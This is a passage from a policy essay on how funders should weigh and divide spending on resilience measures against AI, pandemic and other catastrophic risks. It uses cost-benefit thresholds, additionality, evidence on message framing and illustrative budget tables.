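The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley's own figure of one in 1,000 is a judgment rather than a derivation. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Someone who puts the decade's entire risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war below one in 1,600 would have to reject the package, however well it worked. The calculation therefore still depends on disputed probabilities, although it avoids the dispute about future generations.

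Shulman and Thornley's case would be stronger if it included several benefits that they name but leave out. The package would also reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes, save lives in other countries, and prevent deaths that people might pay more to avoid than a death on the road. They also leave out refuges, shelters where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they do poorly even in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would have the government spend only as much on them as citizens are willing to contribute for moral reasons. At $5 a person each year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

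About $300 billion of the spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for biological threats, and they justify this part with something very like the present-threat test. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion a year that the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of that size is easily achievable. If the measures lowered the chance by 15% instead of 20%, they would be worth $24 billion a year and fail the test, so they belong with the measures that pass under generous counting.

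The AI part of the package is much smaller, at up to $10 billion for safety and governance research, and has almost no present payoff. But if it is valued the same way as the whole package, it repays its cost if it has more than about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone and arrives at far larger sums, also without giving weight to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. How much of that is worth spending depends on how much the spending can reduce the risk.

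In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction after about a decade. Half of this risk cannot be removed at any price, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs.

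In 33.1% of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. Jones explains that this happens when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their central values, Jones's approximate formula gives zero if the risk is below about a third of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the central case.

The figure for effectiveness is the weakest input, since nobody has tried spending anything close to this much. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, such as a risk spread evenly between 0% and 2%, so it is not the probability that large spending is justified. Jones also doesn't say what the money would buy. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, 28 times what Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety and governance over a decade. The estimate is good evidence that an effective defence could be worth a great deal,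 but it doesn't help much in judging whether any particular defence works.

This matters most for cheap measures, because expected-value arithmetic justifies them almost too easily. If a national plan for loss of control costs $50 million over a decade, including staff and exercises, and preventing a global catastrophe is worth $646 trillion, as Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply, then one chance in 13 million of preventing one is enough to justify the plan. Supporters of any proposal, even a useless one, can claim that much, and no reviewer can tell one chance in 13 million from one in 13 billion.

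The cost of false alarms is easier to judge. Gruetzemacher's responses include automatic cut-offs and, at the extreme, shutting down the power supply. If the plan has a 1% chance over the decade of causing a needless shutdown that costs $10 billion, it loses $100 million on average, twice its price, even if no AI system ever escapes control, so its N is below zero. A plan that settles who may order a shutdown, and includes rehearsals at a test site, avoids most of this danger. It also lets the reviewer check, for example, whether the staff can disconnect a data centre within an hour.

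## Deciding who should pay and how to divide a budget

Present threats alone easily justify spare vaccine factories, yet governments have not built them on nearly the scale that Glennerster and colleagues propose. Hallegatte found the same puzzle in Mumbai's flood defences. If present threats already justify a measure, a funder needs to know why nobody has paid for it, because the right response depends on the reason.

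In 2021 the G20 High Level Independent Panel recommended $15 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness. In *Closing the Deal* (2025), the panel still called preparedness a "no-regrets investment", but reported that funding had fallen far short of that sum.

### Why worthwhile measures go unbought

One explanation is that much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. If air cleaners prevent 10% of pupils' infections, Kaufman's school superintendent pays $20 per pupil and keeps $15 of state funding that absences would have cost the district, while the pupils' families save $30. The district loses $5 per pupil, so the superintendent has good reason to refuse. A health ministry could change that decision with a grant of slightly more than $5 per pupil. The country would gain $10 per pupil, which is the families' $30 minus the $20 cost. This leaves out the $15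 of state funding, which only moves between public budgets. Districts may exaggerate their shortfall, though, if they expect the ministry to pay the full $20.

Countries are in a similar position, since one that stops an outbreak early also protects its neighbours. According to the G20 High Level Independent Panel, low-income countries spent about $3.50 per person on pandemic preparedness and response in 2022, 78% of it from outside funders, while high-income countries spent $122. The panel wants every country to spend 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP. For a country with an income of $60,000 per head, the top of that range is $120 per person, so rich countries may need to spend little more at home to meet the target, although 2022 was still a Covid year and the panel admits that the spending data are poor. The larger gap is probably in international funding.

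The panel also wants richer countries to spend 0.5% to 1% of their security and defence budgets on biosecurity, disease surveillance and faster vaccines. This makes sense where the benefit comes from preventing deliberate attacks, which are already a defence ministry's responsibility, but it is harder to justify for flu. The panel is fairly open about its other reason, that defence budgets are growing while health budgets are under strain.

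In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha applies the same explanation to AI companies. A company that slows its work or pays for standby capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company would rather leave such measures to the others. Countries may have more reason to pay for their own measures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that loses less to AI accidents and misuse could end up ahead of the one that built the best systems.

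Another explanation is that attention fades after a crisis. In 2017 the World Bank called this "panic and neglect", quoted in Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect*. Donors gave about $6.5 billion in aid for pandemic preparedness from 1990 to 2021, or roughly $200 million a year. Total health aid then fell to $39.1 billion in 2025, less than half its 2021 peak, according to estimates in Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). Some fall was inevitable because much of the 2021 money was for the emergency itself. But the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) notes that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for Covid vaccines.

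Voters often get the blame for this neglect. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Yet the paper estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, according to *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021).

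Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual interpretation. In their surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. One survey used a non-random online sample of 2,932 adults, but its results are consistent with real votes, in which ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as others. Voters may want prevention but not hear about it when a politician funds it. State legislators also underestimate voters' interest, according to research summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If so, a funder could achieve a lot by publicising what a programme has prevented and by getting governments to commit several years' money soon after a crisis.

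Poor coordination is a harder problem. Suppose a clean-air programme costs 80 and saves the health ministry 50, the schools 30 and the labour ministry 20. It saves 100 in total, but each department that looks only at its own budget will reject it. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think such difficulties explain much of the neglect of resilience in the United States. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and somebody to get warnings and advice to hospitals, schools and small businesses. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have left the federal government bad at this. Restricting AI companies looks easier because the president can act alone. They add that the federal government has not even acted on proposals that both sides of the AI dispute support, such as transparency rules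 and audits.

If they are right, more money may not help much, because a grant can sit unspent while three agencies negotiate. A funder could pay for the staff who negotiate, or favour measures that one organisation can carry out alone.

The estimate may also be wrong. The G20 panel's first report promised a return of 300 to one, and a funder should be suspicious when so few others have pursued a return that large, although funders would also be reluctant if the benefits were spread across the whole world. *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the sceptical case. It argues that the forecasts of deaths depend on catastrophes larger than any since modern antibiotics arrived, and that the forecasts of economic losses treat Covid's lockdowns as unavoidable. It also points out that the $31 billion or more a year that international bodies have requested for preparedness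 is about eight times what the world spends on malaria.

Both sides have a stake in the debate. The Brownstone Institute, an American critic of Covid restrictions, supported the sceptics' research. Rachel Glennerster sits on the G20 panel, which takes its estimate of over $700 billion in annual losses from her paper. Spare vaccine factories could be justified even if that estimate is badly wrong, but most measures have a much smaller margin for error. The malaria comparison still matters for the factories, because passing the test only shows that building them is better than doing nothing.

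A funder can sometimes rule out explanations for why a measure hasn't been adopted. The recovery drills reduce the hospital's own losses by more than they cost, and the hospital needs no one's permission to run them. If real hospitals with similar figures still don't run them, the likely reasons are inattention or a bad estimate, and asking a few managers why they said no would help show which.

### What a grant adds

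A measure can be well worth its cost and still be a poor use of a particular funder's money if it would have been done without that money. The difference the money makes is called its additionality.

Suppose a clean-air programme costs $10 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm a year. A foundation that pays for ten years appears to get $200 million of benefit for $100 million. But if the health ministry would have started the same programme in year three, the foundation has added only the first two years of benefit, worth $40 million. Its other $80 million replaces money the ministry would have spent.

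Now suppose the foundation could instead spend the $100 million on planning for loss of control over an AI system. It values this planning at $130 million after allowing for how unlikely the threat is, and no one else has offered to pay for it. Funding the planning would then add $130 million in value, compared with $40 million for the clean air, although only the clean air passes the present-threat test.

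The comparison depends on what the ministry really does. If it never starts the programme, the clean air adds the full $200 million and is the better choice. Let q be the probability that the ministry starts in year three, and assume that otherwise it never does. The clean-air grant then adds

40 + 160(1 − q) = 200 − 160q,

which equals 130 when q is about 44%. This treats the ministry's freed $80 million as worthless. If the ministry spends it on something that just repays its cost, the grant adds 200 − 80q, and q has to reach about 88% before the plan is better.

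The foundation needs to predict what the ministry will do, which may differ from what it ought to do. G20 leaders endorsed the estimates of the preparedness gap in 2022, but most of the money didn't arrive. A line in next year's budget is much better evidence of funding than a summit declaration. The foundation could also offer to pay for only the first two years, getting $40 million of benefit for $20 million, and ask the ministry to commit in writing to take over. However, the ministry might delay its own funding if it sees that a donor is willing to pay.

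Funders should also ask whether someone else would pay for a measure that only AI risk justifies. It may have no other funder, because health and security departments gain nothing from it in an ordinary year. But the OpenAI Foundation and other donors are looking for work on AI risk to fund, and a proposal that one of them is about to approve doesn't need a second donor.

### Does stressing co-benefits win support?

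Advocates of AI resilience often hope that talking about flu or ordinary crime will win over people who don't care about AI. Researchers have tested a similar approach in climate policy, with conflicting results.

Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants imagined their country after people had acted on climate change, and said whether things like the economy, disease and people's kindness would be better or worse. Those who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to take political and personal action and to promise part of a $150 prize to an environmental group. Among participants who accepted that climate change is real, these expectations predicted action about as well as thinking that the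 problem is important. The pattern was similar among the 908 who doubted it is real. Expecting less pollution and disease, the co-benefits that campaigners mention most often, was the weakest motivator overall.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,675 Americans. Each person read a randomly assigned text that justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, by jobs and innovation, by stronger communities or by better health. Which text people read had no reliable effect on their support, even among sceptics. In the first experiment, the texts that gave reasons other than reducing risk seemed to lower sceptics' support, though this could have been chance.

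These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Bain and colleagues found a correlation, which they acknowledge doesn't establish a cause. Generous people might both expect a kinder society and give more to charity. Even if such beliefs lead to action, reading one short text may not change them. Bernauer and McGrath suggest that most people have already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more has little effect.

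Later experiments are more favourable to health messages. *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support* (2022) randomly varied messages in five countries and found that health themes raised support for climate policy, even among people unconcerned about climate change. Anthropocene Magazine's *Researchers discover how to frame climate communications* (2022) adds that the health theme did not raise support in Germany and that economic themes did not raise it anywhere, which is nearly the reverse of Bain and colleagues' ranking. A trial with more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa found health messages twice as effective as traditional ones, according to the Mail & Guardian, though the effect may still be small if traditional messages have little effect. ThePrint quotes the lead researcher as saying that people want more government action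 when they learn how the climate is harming their health. That message is about the threat itself, so it is closer to warning people about AI than to mentioning flu.

Published successes may also give too favourable a picture. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* (2024), by Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, covers 121 experiments, of which 111 reported a significant main effect. The team also surveyed the researchers, and 63 replied. Of these, 50 had also found effects that were not significant, 38 of those had tried to publish them, and only 24 had succeeded, usually by including them alongside significant ones. When the team reanalysed ten studies using a stricter method, differences between supporters of different parties often disappeared. Bernauer and McGrath are both on the team, so it isn't neutral in their disagreement with Bain, but other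 researchers can check its counts.

Stressing co-benefits therefore seems unlikely to change public opinion much, though it might work better for AI resilience than for climate policy. Bernauer and McGrath acknowledge that such messages may influence people who know little about an issue or have no firm view, which probably describes most school boards considering an AI defence.

Giving people the actual costs and benefits may be more useful. Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans about measures such as a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and randomly varied what they were told about cost and effectiveness. Support rose when the measure was cheaper or worked better, with similar effects among Democrats and Republicans. Having lived through a disaster had no consistent effect on support. So an advocate of air cleaners may not need a better slogan if they can show a superintendent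 credible values of N and C.

### A procedure for dividing a budget

Most boards can't agree on the probability of an AI threat, so they need a budgeting procedure that limits how much their decisions depend on it. With perfect estimates, a funder could rank every measure by expected net value per dollar and fund the highest-ranked first.

1. Split each proposal into parts that could be bought separately. Estimate C, N and A for each part, and find out who else might pay.
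2. Before ranking anything, reserve a stated share of the budget for measures that fail the present-threat test.
3. Spend the rest on measures that pass, in order of net value per dollar, or (N − C)/C. Skip any that someone else will soon fund.
4. Spend the reserve on measures whose threshold probability is well below the funder's own estimate of the threat.
5. Write down what evidence would change the split, and set a date to review it.

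Suppose a funder has $100 million and reserves 30% of it, leaving $70 million to divide among the measures that pass. The first table lists the measures the funder can choose from. All figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Present payoff (N) | Net value per dollar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination drive | 30 | 90 | $2.00 | Leave to the health ministry, which has budgeted for it |
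| Hospital recovery drills | 20 | 34 | $0.70 | Fund |
| Classroom air cleaners | 50 | 75 | $0.50 | Fund |
| Wastewater monitoring | 30 | 36 | $0.20 | No money left |

The funder is right not to fund the vaccination drive, even though it is the best measure on the list. If two measures that pass are about equally good, the funder should prefer the one whose protection carries over better to AI-enabled threats.

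The second table lists the measures competing for the $30 million reserve. Each estimate is the funder's own probability of the particular threat the measure addresses.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Present payoff (N) | Extra payoff (A) | Threshold | Funder's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control planning | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 3% | Fund |
| Register of AI agent incidents | 5 | 0 | 50 | 10% | 30% | Fund |
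| Hospital security maintenance | 15 | 6 | 30 | 30% | 50% | Fund |
| Refuges | 20 | 0 | 200 | 10% | 1% | Reject |

If the funder's estimates are right, the reserve has an expected net value of $36 million. If none of the AI threats arrives, it returns only $6 million of the $30 million spent, a loss of $24 million. Without a reserve, the funder would have bought wastewater monitoring and gained $6 million, so the reserve's total cost in that case is $30 million. A board member who thinks AI risk is nonsense can use that figure to argue for reserving a smaller share of the budget, without arguing about each measure.

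The 30% has no deeper justification, and a funder that exists to reduce AI risk might reserve most of its budget. Choosing the share first is more important than the exact figure, because the measures that pass are easier to defend and will otherwise tend to use up the money.

New information should change the split. The air cleaners' payoff of $75 million assumes that they prevent 10% of pupils' infections. If a good trial finds that they prevent only 5%, the payoff falls to $37.5 million and the cleaners fail the test. Security maintenance should lose its place on the list if the funder's estimate of the probability of a wave of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals falls below 30%. If the health ministry drops the vaccination drive from its budget, the drive should go to the top of the list.

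The review date depends on how fast this evidence arrives. A trial of air cleaners needs at least two winters, but AI models' hacking ability rose sharply between AISI's tests in April and December 2026. An annual review of the cyber measures could easily be too slow, so this funder might review them every six months.

### Stopping after the easy measures

The most serious risk in this procedure is that the funder will buy the drills and the air cleaners, announce that it has dealt with AI resilience, and never spend the reserve. Preston and colleagues warn of a similar problem in climate adaptation. They argue that no-regrets measures are cautious by nature and soon reach their limits, so more ambitious measures have to follow promptly. But people who take one step against a risk often lose interest in taking another, a tendency known as single-action bias. Preston and colleagues think that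 encouraging first steps without saying what comes next makes this more likely. They also cite a 2012 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which describes low-regrets measures as "starting points".

Preston and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence for the bias but don't measure how often it stops adaptation. An easy first measure could also encourage further adaptation, and Kaufman expects everyday use of air cleaners to make a larger programme easier. It is hard to predict whether a school board would treat its new filters as the start of such a programme or as proof that its work is finished.

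A funder can make the second outcome less likely by deciding on the next step when it approves the current one. For example, the grant for hospital drills could set a date for a harder drill. The funder could also publish a list of threats that its purchases don't address, which for the portfolio above would include a pathogen that spreads through food.

The reserve also needs protection at the review. By then the drills will have shortened some real computer failures, but probably no AI system will have escaped, so the loss-of-control plan will have prevented nothing. If the board compares the two by harm avoided so far, it will cut the plan. It should instead judge the plan by what it can observe, such as how a rehearsal went, and cut it if the rehearsals go badly or the estimated chance of the threat falls below 1%.
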